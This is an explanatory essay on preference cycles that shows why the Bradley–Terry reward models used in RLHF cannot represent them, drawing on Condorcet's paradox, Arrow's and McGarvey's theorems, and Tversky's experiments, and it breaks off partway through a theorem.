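# When Preference Cycles Are Legitimate and Training Them Away Does Harm

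## What a preference cycle is and why AI systems are trained to avoid it

A preference cycle is a series of strict preferences that leads back to its start. For example, someone might drink coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. They cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when cups taste the same they prefer the one with less sugar. They therefore prefer one lump to two, and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and because they have a sweet tooth, they prefer three to one. The example appears in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), in which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that rational preferences never form a cycle.

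Economists and decision theorists have mostly treated cycles as errors. The standard way of training AI systems on human judgments cannot represent cycles, because it reduces the judgments to one score per response, and scores can always be ranked. This is a loss only if some cycles carry information worth keeping. Some might, as in the case of the coffee drinker, whose three preferences each have an intelligible reason.

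### Transitivity, completeness and acyclicity

A preference is a person's or group's ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts from two relations, strict preference (A is better than B, written $A \succ B$) and indifference (the two are equally good, written $A \sim B$). "At least as good as" covers both. Theorists usually impose some or all of the following conditions on these relations.

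- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or holds them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The same then holds for strict preference and for indifference taken separately.
- Acyclicity: no chain of strict preferences, however long, returns to the option it started from.

A person violates completeness if they cannot say which is worse, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, but would not call them equally bad. The preferences in the coffee example violate both transitivity and acyclicity, which is the weaker condition.

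Completeness and transitivity get so much attention because numbers have both properties. To represent preferences numerically is to give each option a number $u$ so that $A \succ B$ exactly when $u(A) > u(B)$. No such numbers exist for a cycle:

1. A over B requires $u(A) > u(B)$, and B over C requires $u(B) > u(C)$.
2. Together these give $u(A) > u(C)$.
3. C over A requires $u(C) > u(A)$, which contradicts line 2.

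Some violations of transitivity are milder than a cycle. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker who likes coffee unsweetened is indifferent between neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Indifference is intransitive here, so the simple numerical representation fails, but adding a threshold fixes it. Each cup gets a number that falls as the sugar rises, and one cup counts as preferred to another only if its number is higher by more than the smallest difference the drinker can taste. A threshold can't fix a cycle of three options, because the numbers would have to fall by more than the threshold at each step and still return to where they began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that preferences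 over a finite set of options can be represented by numbers and thresholds if and only if they are acyclic, even when the threshold may vary from pair to pair.

The difference also affects choice. Without the rule about taking less sugar, the first drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. No option is preferred to two lumps or to three, so either is a sensible choice. With the rule, the drinker prefers some other cup to each cup, so an agent who chooses an option only if no other is preferred to it has nothing to choose.

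### How preference training works

Developers train language models on preferences when software cannot check the answers. Software can check a sum or run a test suite, but it cannot check which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, an example Nathan Lambert gives in *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single number, the scalar reward. Finally, they have the language model produce responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

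Preference data comes from annotators who read a prompt and two responses and mark the better one. On some forms, they rate how strongly they prefer it. Anthropic's early form used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Other forms allow a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

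The annotator can also be an AI model. Good human data are expensive and hard to arrange, and the RLHF Book reports that many newer teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. A judge model, which is a language model that compares other models' responses, can also supply the reward directly. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), on training models to write long research answers, includes a baseline in which a judge model must name exactly one winner for each pair of responses, and each response's reward is its share of wins. If there are three responses and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each wins one of its two comparisons, so all three get the same reward. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text used during reinforcement learning, so such data are still part of current practice.

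Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two responses to it. $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $r(x,y)$ is the number the reward model assigns to $y$. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference $t$ into a probability between 0 and 1 ($e$ is the constant 2.718...). Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

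To fit the reward model, the training procedure uses the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from recorded choices. It assigns each comparison a penalty of $\log(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2 and about 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Adjusting the model to reduce the total penalty raises the rewards of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

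The last step trains the language model to raise its average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal solution, given in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. With $\beta = 3$, if one response's reward is higher than another's by 1, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 20. Small differences in reward can therefore become large differences in behaviour. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, combines fitting the rewards and training the model into one step but keeps the same link between choices and reward differences.

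The formula uses only differences in reward, so the model's predictions constrain one another. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, each reward difference is 1. A's reward therefore exceeds C's by 2, and the model must predict that A beats C 88 percent of the time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that if $y$ scores above $y'$ and $y'$ above $y''$, then $y$ scores above $y''$, so no reward model of this kind can express a cycle.

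*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce a set of comparisons exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared responses. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40, each comparison contributes about 0.41 and the loop sums to about 1.22, so no Bradley–Terry rewards can match these preferences exactly. The rewards are fitted anyway. When all three pairs are sampled equally, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50–50 for every pair, just as it would if the annotators had tossed coins. In real votes comparing chatbots, Xing found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would produce.

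### Why developers want transitive preferences

The most basic reason AI systems are trained to avoid preference cycles is that the training method needs a number to maximize. The theoretical justification for using one is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, a single utility function represents them, and the agent chooses well by maximizing its expected value. Lambert says that RLHF relies on this result, but that essentially none of its conditions hold for the people who supply the data. Their preferences change while they label, depend on how the options are framed, involve several dimensions at once, and can become intransitive when the options are complex. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects more broadly that the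 dominant methods take for granted that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. These objections mean that the theorem can't justify the method, though they don't show that the method fails in practice.

Scoring responses also takes less work than comparing every pair. Picking the best of 16 candidates takes 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Sorting algorithms save work in a similar way. Once they have placed A above B and B above C, they treat A as above C without comparing the two. In a cycle, C is preferred to A, so that inference is wrong, and the final order depends on which pairs the algorithm compared first.

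Leaderboards also need an order, because they publish rankings. Arena, formerly LMArena, asks visitors to choose between the answers of two anonymous models and ranks the models from the votes. Its ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, fits a Bradley–Terry model to those votes. Under Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, a model appears only once it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that if the comparisons are intransitive, there may be no coherent overall ranking. It cites AlpacaEval, an automated test that compares models with a reference model, where cycles made the ranking depend on the choice of reference.

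In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) recounts an old dispute over whether a ranking ought to exist in such cases. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference with length. Numbers could not measure length if "longer than" were not transitive, and he argued that we should interpret "preferred to" the same way. Paul Anand, an economist, answered with sports teams. The top team may usually beat the second, while a lower-ranked team may have the right line-up to beat the top one, and nobody thinks the results are mistaken. A contest between chatbots looks at least as much like a sports league as like a comparison of lengths, so Anand's analogy seems the better one here, although a league still has to publish a ranking.

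Cycles are also taken as a reason to distrust a model that judges answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, assume that a reliable judge has coherent preferences. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions, had judge models compare every pair twice with the order swapped, and counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for the whole set to form a ranking, with ties allowed. Judges that needed fewer changes also tended to do better on RewardBench2, a benchmark with known right answers (a rank correlation of about 0.88). Human judges were also inconsistent, which Feng and colleagues took as a sign that human annotation may not be a reliable standard. *TrustJudge* (2025) likewise treats cycles in judges' verdicts as violations of rational preference and tries to reduce them.

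The correlation is evidence about judges overall, but it doesn't show that any particular cycle was a mistake, because stronger models may be both more accurate and more consistent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency is a poor proxy for a judge's quality, because the comparisons that dominate counts of inconsistencies are often the ones that matter least for recovering the right ranking. These counts also mix mild violations with severe ones. Most of the transitivity failures in *TrustJudge* came from ties, where a judge called X equal to Y and Y equal to Z but not X equal to Z. This is the same problem as in the example of the thousand cups of coffee, and a threshold would resolve it.

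### Whose cycle, from what cause, and with what authority

Calling a cycle an error assumes answers to three separate questions. One is whose preferences cycle. They may be those of a single person, like the coffee drinker, or of a judge model. The cycle may also exist only at the level of a group, since majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter's own ranking is transitive. This is easy to miss in training data. The probability in the Bradley–Terry formula is the share of all annotators who favour one response, so the pooled preferences may cycle even if no individual annotator's do. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

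Some cycles have an explanation, while others are just random error. The coffee drinker's cycle comes from a limit of taste combined with a rule for breaking ties. Xing offers a less flattering explanation. Annotators have limited attention, and a difference that matters may be obvious in one pair of responses and hard to spot in another. This uneven attention can make the log-odds fail the loop test even if every annotator would endorse the same ranking after enough thought. The pattern is systematic, so more data would not remove it, but it comes from what people overlooked and gives no reason to think the cycle reflects how good the responses really are.

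Explaining a preference cycle doesn't settle whether it should guide action. Veit thinks there is no general answer about transitivity, because a model that assumes it can work well for one purpose and mislead for another. Gustafsson thinks there is a general answer and bases it on the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with what it started with, minus the money it paid. Even without a trader, the coffee drinker who can explain all three preferences still has to pick a cup, and for every cup there is another the drinker likes better.

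## Cycles that come from combining many people's rankings

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when no member's do. Suppose 100 annotators each rank three responses to the same prompt from best to worst.

| Number of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C |
| 34 | B, C, A |
| 20 | C, A, B |
| 6 | B, A, C |

For each pair, count the annotators who put one response above the other:

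- A beats B by 60 to 40 (the groups of 40 and 20 prefer A).
- B beats C by 80 to 20 (everyone but the group of 20 prefers B).
- C beats A by 54 to 46 (the groups of 34 and 20 prefer C).

This is a Condorcet cycle. All 100 rankings are transitive, and nobody has misread a response or misreported a preference. But whichever response a developer picks, a majority would prefer another, so there is no Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority comparison). The example also fails the test for Bradley–Terry rewards, since the log-odds around the loop sum to about 1.95 instead of zero.

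The cycle is possible because each majority is a different group of people. Anyone with a transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three majority verdicts. If everyone's ranking is transitive and the same people judge every pair, the three majorities can therefore add up to at most 200 percent, and the smallest can't exceed two thirds. Here they add up to 194 percent. If 70 percent of the same annotators preferred A to B, 70 percent B to C and 70 percent C to A, some of them would have to have cyclic preferences themselves.

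The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the paradox in 1785. The smallest version has three voters, who rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. According to *Public Choice* (2024), a history of the economic study of politics, the economist Duncan Black took up the problem in the 1940s and was surprised to find only two predecessors, Condorcet and Charles Dodgson, the Oxford logician better known as Lewis Carroll.

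### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting on pairs is only one aggregation rule, so perhaps a better rule would avoid the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid it without some other cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective preference:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
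- Social ordering: the result is always complete and transitive. It may contain ties but never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, the collective preference is also for X over Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective preference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective preference between X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X against Y, and not on where they place other options.

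With more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting fails only social ordering.

One proof uses Condorcet's three rankings. A group is decisive if the collective preference is for X over Y whenever all its members prefer X to Y. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive. Any decisive group of two or more people can be split into two parts, P and Q. Suppose P ranks the options A, B, C, while Q ranks them B, C, A and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. P and Q both prefer B to C, so B comes above C in the collective ranking. If A also comes above C, P has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers C to A. If A does not come above C, then B must come above A, and Q has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers A to B. Independence means that whoever prevailed would still have done so if people had placed the third option elsewhere, and a further step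 extends this power to every pair. So every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the argument leaves a single decisive person, a dictator.

Every aggregation rule must therefore give up at least one condition. A rule that gives up unrestricted domain works only if people's rankings have something in common. Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Suppose A is a long answer, B is medium and C is short, and annotators care only about length. The preferences of the 20 who ranked them C, A, B are not single-peaked, because they put the medium answer last. If they had ranked them C, B, A, the medium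 answer would have beaten the long one by 60 to 40 and the short one by 80 to 20.

People often care about more than one thing, though. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, his 1950 article on the theorem, Arrow pointed to proposals before Congress for federal aid to education. The options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to public and parochial (church-run) schools. These lie on a line from least to most spending, but someone who thinks it unfair to leave out parochial schools may like the middle option least.

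Giving up social ordering means accepting cycles at least sometimes. A compromise is to require strict preference, but not indifference, to be transitive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, only oligarchies meet this requirement. The oligarchs get their way whenever they all agree, and each can veto any collective preference that goes against their own.

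Giving up weak Pareto means overruling a unanimous preference. A developer does this by forbidding a dangerous kind of answer even if every annotator prefers it, though Arrow thought this option hardly worth debating. Giving up non-dictatorship is the simplest way to get a transitive result. A developer could train only on the rankings of one trusted expert.

Many voting rules give up independence. The Borda count, for example, gives each option points for its place in each ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case with three voters and four options, where a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. Ordinary reward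 fitting has a similar weakness, since how it ranks two responses can depend on which other responses were in the pool.

Collecting more than rankings also makes it possible to satisfy versions of all five conditions. If people grade options on a shared scale, such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", ordering the options by their median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions as restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged this possibility late in life. The method requires "good" to mean much the same to everyone. If people's standards differ too much, the grades provide no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

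### McGarvey's theorem

McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that simple majority voting can produce any pattern of wins and ties between pairs of candidates, not only a cycle of three. For every such pattern, some finite set of voters, each with a strict transitive ranking, will produce exactly those outcomes. *What majority decisions are possible* (2009) builds on this result.

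The construction needs two voters for each pair. Suppose X should beat Y. One voter ranks X first, Y second and the other options below them in any order. A second voter ranks those other options in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y. The two voters disagree about every pair except X and Y, so their votes on those pairs cancel out and X gets a two-vote lead over Y. With $n$ options this takes at most $n(n-1)$ voters, so 90 annotators are enough to produce any pattern among ten responses.

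A cycle in pooled comparisons is therefore not, by itself, evidence that any annotator was inconsistent. The theorem covers only the direction of each majority, but the size of a majority can still be informative, as the two-thirds limit shows.

### Does a group need a transitive ranking?

In a 1954 article, the economist James Buchanan objected to the social ordering condition itself. Arrow had asked whether a group's preferences could be rational in the way a person's are, and Buchanan replied that a group is not an agent and has no preferences of its own. He wrote that voting and markets rest on "the philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx, 2017, *Quotation of the Day*).

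Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained the reasoning more fully in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They argued that only individuals have goals and make choices. A group decision is whatever an agreed rule produces from those choices, so there is no reason to expect a series of group decisions to be orderly. They also saw no reason to want such order, even if changing the rules could achieve it. But they assumed that each person's ranking is transitive, because otherwise they could not explain the order visible in economic and political life.

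In his 1954 article, Buchanan also saw a benefit in majority cycles. If another majority can defeat any policy, then policies are provisional and today's losers have a chance of winning later, so no majority can impose its will on the same minority forever.

Arrow answered in the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* that transitivity makes a collective choice independent of the path taken to it. In the example of the 100 annotators, comparing A with B first and then the winner with C makes C the final choice, while starting with B and C makes A the final choice. The annotators' opinions are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the order of the comparisons. This is a reason to dislike cycles even if groups are not agents. However, the economist Charles Plott later showed that path independence requires only strict preferences to be transitive, so Arrow did not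 need full transitivity.

A more practical reply is that somebody still has to choose. Buchanan's defence of cycles works best for a legislature, which can repeal this year's law next year. A language model has to answer each prompt, and its training has already determined how. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting one reward to annotators who disagree aggregates their preferences, fixing the trade-offs between competing values while obscuring how the conflict was resolved. The annotators may not be an agent, but the trained model acts like one because it applies the same trade-offs in every conversation.

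This reply shows that developers need a rule for choosing a response, but not that they need a transitive ranking of every response. A rule could pick one response, or give several a chance of being picked, as a maximal lottery does, without ranking the rest. Buchanan's argument is a good reason not to treat a cycle in pooled preferences as a mistake to correct, but it doesn't help decide what the model should answer.

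### How often majorities cycle

Theorists usually start by assuming that every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely, an assumption called impartial culture. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of these (5.6 percent) produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the share approaches 8.8 percent. Adding options raises it much faster than adding voters. In simulations with 25 voters and ten options, nearly half the elections have no Condorcet winner.

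Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved what happens as the number of options keeps growing. In their theorem, $m$ annotators each have a strict, transitive ranking of all $n$ responses to a prompt, and the rankings are independent of one another. If $m$ and $n$ are both at least 3, then

$$P(\text{at least one Condorcet cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

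where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The quantity that grows is the number of responses. The number of annotators can stay fixed, and three are enough.

Liu and colleagues proved this bound both for rankings drawn from impartial culture and for rankings drawn from the Luce model. In the Luce model, each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, and an annotator fills the ranking from the top down. The chance that a response takes the next place is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses not yet placed. All weights must lie between two fixed positive limits, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest. The constants then depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

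The probability rises quickly under impartial culture because each additional group of three responses is another chance for a cycle. If 300 responses are divided into 100 separate groups of three, then with three annotators each group has a 5.6 percent chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others. The chance that no group forms one is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3 percent, and the chance of having no cycles at all is lower still because cycles can also cut across the groups.

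Liu and colleagues also proved that, when no pair is tied, some reward model can put every pair of responses in the majority's order if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They conclude that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. This conclusion needs qualifying, because a single cycle counts as failure, even if it is among responses that no sensible rule would choose. In one of their own examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero as responses are added, but far more slowly than the chance of having no cycle. With three annotators it is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner only about ten times less likely. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, had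 already established the rate for odd numbers of voters under impartial culture.

A more serious qualification is that the cycles come from drawing a small panel from the population. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log \lambda_i$ as the reward, so a reward model can represent the population perfectly. If the responses stay the same and have different weights, the cycles eventually disappear as annotators are added. The theorem is therefore good evidence that small panels comparing many responses will produce cyclic majorities, but much weaker evidence that the preferences of a whole population are cyclic, as they would be if the population were divided in the same proportions as the 100 annotators.

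Real elections rarely produce cycles at the top. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined 1,936 elections with ranked ballots. Sixteen of them, or 0.8 percent, had no Condorcet winner: 2 of 538 in the United States, 14 of 1,070 in Scotland and none of 328 in Australia. One of the American cases was a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters. Head to head, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked them the other way, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

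Cycles are more common in small polls. Todd and Volić also found no Condorcet winner in about 26 percent of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, though some of these were ties, which are common when few people vote. In an earlier set of the service's polls, Andrew Myers, who runs it, found cycles in 17 percent of those with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1 percent of those with at least 100.

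Other kinds of rankings vary even more. In the datasets collected for *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86 percent of elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 percent of those that ranked cities did. In another 28 percent of the city elections, some city was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. In the remaining 35 percent, every city lost to some other city, which is possible only if there is a cycle. In the datasets where the individual rankings were most alike, about 96 percent of elections had a Condorcet winner.

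These figures are compatible with the theory because elections differ from its assumptions in ways that make cycles less likely. The elections studied by Todd and Volić had five to seven candidates on average, while the theorem of Liu and colleagues describes what happens as the number of options grows. The elections also had thousands of voters. Under impartial culture, the population is evenly split on every pair, so chance decides each majority however many people vote. If opinion leans slightly one way, the majority in a large electorate will almost always lean the same way, so the majorities cycle only if opinion in the population does. Voters also tend to place candidates on a common line, such as left to right, which makes their preferences closer to single-peaked. Finally, the election studies count only contests without a Condorcet winner, so they miss cycles among the losing candidates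 in contests that have one.

Preference data for AI systems have more in common with the small online polls. A language model can produce almost unlimited responses to a prompt, few people compare any two of them, and the responses differ in accuracy, tone, length and other qualities. But annotators agree that many responses are bad, which makes cycles less likely than they would be if rankings were random. Cycles are most likely among the good responses, where people disagree about which qualities matter most.

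## Cycles that come from weighing several criteria

A single judge can produce a cycle the same way the 100 annotators did, with criteria in place of voters. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their business plan will work, and a judge gives each of three responses a score out of ten.

| Response | Accuracy | Kindness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 7 |

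If the judge prefers whichever response is better on most criteria, A beats B (on accuracy and brevity), B beats C (on accuracy and kindness) and C beats A (on kindness and brevity). The scores never change and the judge makes no mistakes, so the cycle comes from the rule for combining the scores.

Some people do seem to choose this way. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Picking whoever is better on two of the three qualities produces this cycle. If all 62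 had chosen by tossing coins, about eight would have produced it. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately. His experiment gives limited support for such a broad conclusion, since most of the students did not choose in this cycle.

### Why fixed scores do not guarantee a ranking

It is tempting to think that if each option has a fixed value, the options must form a ranking. The philosopher Daniel Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, shows that this requires a further assumption. He separates three claims:

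- One option is better than another exactly when its value is higher.
- An option keeps the same value whatever the alternative.
- Values line up like numbers on a ruler, so that each corresponds to a real number and higher values correspond to greater numbers.

Together these claims entail transitivity, but the first two alone do not, because a value could be a list, such as (9, 4, 6) for response A. Whether preferences are transitive then depends on the rule for comparing lists. Adding the entries reduces each list to one number, which makes preferences transitive. Preferring whichever list is higher on more entries can produce cycles.

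Muñoz argues against Larry Temkin, a philosopher who explains failures of transitivity by saying that an option's value depends on what it is compared with. The argument also applies to reward models, because a scalar reward builds in all three claims. It can therefore misrepresent even a single consistent judge whose scores never change.

### Counting, adding and exchange rates

Counting ignores how much better an option is on each criterion. C beats A because it is one point briefer and three points kinder, even though A is six points more accurate, and C would still win with an accuracy score of zero. Muñoz accepts this objection and uses the rule only to show that cycles are possible. He finds it ridiculous to insist that something better in two ways but vastly worse in a third must be better overall.

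Adding does take account of size. The totals are 20 for B, 19 for A and 17 for C, which is a ranking. But these totals assume that a point of accuracy is worth exactly as much as a point of kindness or brevity, and nothing in the scores supports that. Let a point of accuracy be worth $w$ points of either of the others. The totals become

$$A: 9w + 10, \qquad B: 8w + 12, \qquad C: 3w + 14.$$

C comes first if the exchange rate $w$ is below 0.4, B if it is between 0.4 and 2, and A if it is above 2. If there is no correct exchange rate, there is no correct total. Arrow had a similar doubt about adding different people's utilities, and Muñoz notes that anyone who shares it might prefer counting to adding. Arrow's theorem also holds for criteria in place of voters, so a rule that uses only each criterion's ranking must violate at least one of his conditions.

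This reply shows that adding the scores may not be possible, but it gives little support to counting. People who can't name an exact exchange rate usually know something about it. Most would agree that, for a question about a business plan, a point of accuracy is worth at least half a point of kindness. That is enough to put B above C but leaves A and B unranked, so the ranking has a gap rather than a cycle. Counting closes the gap by treating a one-point lead and a six-point lead as equally important, which is at least as arbitrary as setting $w$ to 1. A better case for cycles would need a rule that takes the size of a lead into account and still produces cycles.

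### Threshold rules

Temkin once considered three options for a new house: no fireplace, an \$800 fireplace and a better one for \$1,100. As Muñoz retells it, the better fireplace seemed worth an extra \$300 and the cheaper one seemed worth \$800, but \$1,100 seemed too much to spend on comfort. So he preferred the better fireplace to the cheaper one, the cheaper one to none, and none to the better one. Muñoz explains this cycle with two fixed criteria, cost and comfort, and a threshold for differences in cost. Cost decides when the difference is above the threshold, and otherwise comfort can decide.

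A critic can reply that if the cheaper fireplace is worth more than \$800 and the upgrade is worth more than \$300, the better fireplace is worth more than \$1,100, so refusing it is a mistake. Temkin's judgments avoid this objection only if a gap of \$1,100 counts for more than gaps of \$800 and \$300 put together. The extra weight has to attach to the gap between the two prices being compared. If each extra dollar spent simply mattered more than the last, each price would still count against an option by a fixed amount. That amount could be weighed against the option's fixed comfort, and the options could be ranked.

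Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer has the same structure, but with a thousand steps. A person wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000, and receives \$10,000 for each step up. They can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each step seems worth taking. But at 1,000 they would be in so much pain that they'd gladly give back all \$10 million to return to 0.

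The threshold is easier to justify here than in the fireplace case, because a difference in pain that nobody can feel is arguably no difference in how bad the pain is, while a \$300 difference is real even when someone ignores it. Even so, if each setting has a fixed score for pain, the score must rise somewhere between 0 and 1,000. The justification doesn't apply to accuracy, because a small factual error is still an error if the judge can't spot it. A judge who ignores small gaps in accuracy can therefore cycle by missing errors, which resembles Xing's explanation of cycles through limited attention.

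### Tversky's experiments

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles with a threshold rule. He used five gambles, each of which paid either a single prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | \$5.00 | \$1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | \$4.75 | \$1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | \$4.50 | \$1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | \$4.25 | \$1.77 |
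| e | 11/24 | \$4.00 | \$1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences and choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the table, but to choose the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart.

He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each judged every pair 20 times. One chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but also chose e over a 85 percent of the time. If we count the option a participant chose more than half the time as the preferred one, six of the eight violated transitivity, always in the predicted direction. For five of them the violations were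 statistically significant. Afterwards one participant described the threshold rule almost exactly but, when asked, did not think it could lead to intransitive choices.

Changing the spacing of the gambles reduced the number of students who met the screening criterion. Of the 36 students in a separate group, 13 met it with the original gambles, six when neighbouring gambles differed more in their chances of winning, and eight when they differed less in their prizes.

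A second experiment used imaginary college applicants, with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He kept 15 of 36 students, estimated how large a gap in ability would decide each student's choice, and built new applicants around that threshold. Of the sets of three applicants, 30.7 percent produced a cycle. Transitive preferences with some random variation would have produced 19.9 percent, and the threshold rule 30.2 percent. One student, shown the cycles, assumed there had been a mistake, but after hearing the rule explained called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

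Tversky selected both the people and the options, so his experiments show that predictable cycles can occur under the right conditions, but not that they are common. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) later disputed whether his data are unambiguous evidence of cycles.

He doubted that such choices are irrational. Comparing complicated options one criterion at a time, and ignoring small gaps, saves effort and usually comes close to a person's "true preference". It goes wrong mainly when someone designs the options to exploit it, as he had. But this argument only justifies using a shortcut. If the shortcut approximates a transitive preference, correcting the cycle loses nothing.

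### Cycles without ignoring anything

Tversky also proved a theorem that makes cycles harder to dismiss as the result of overlooking small differences. Suppose a judge uses all the information. For each criterion $i$, the judge takes the difference $\delta_i$ between the scores of options $x$ and $y$ and converts it into an advantage $\phi_i(\delta_i)$. The functions $\phi_i$ are continuous, larger differences always give larger advantages, and swapping the two options only reverses the sign. The judge prefers $x$ to $y$ when the advantages add up to more than zero:

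$$\phi_1(\delta_1) + \phi_2(\delta_2) + \dots + \phi_n(\delta_n) > 0.$$

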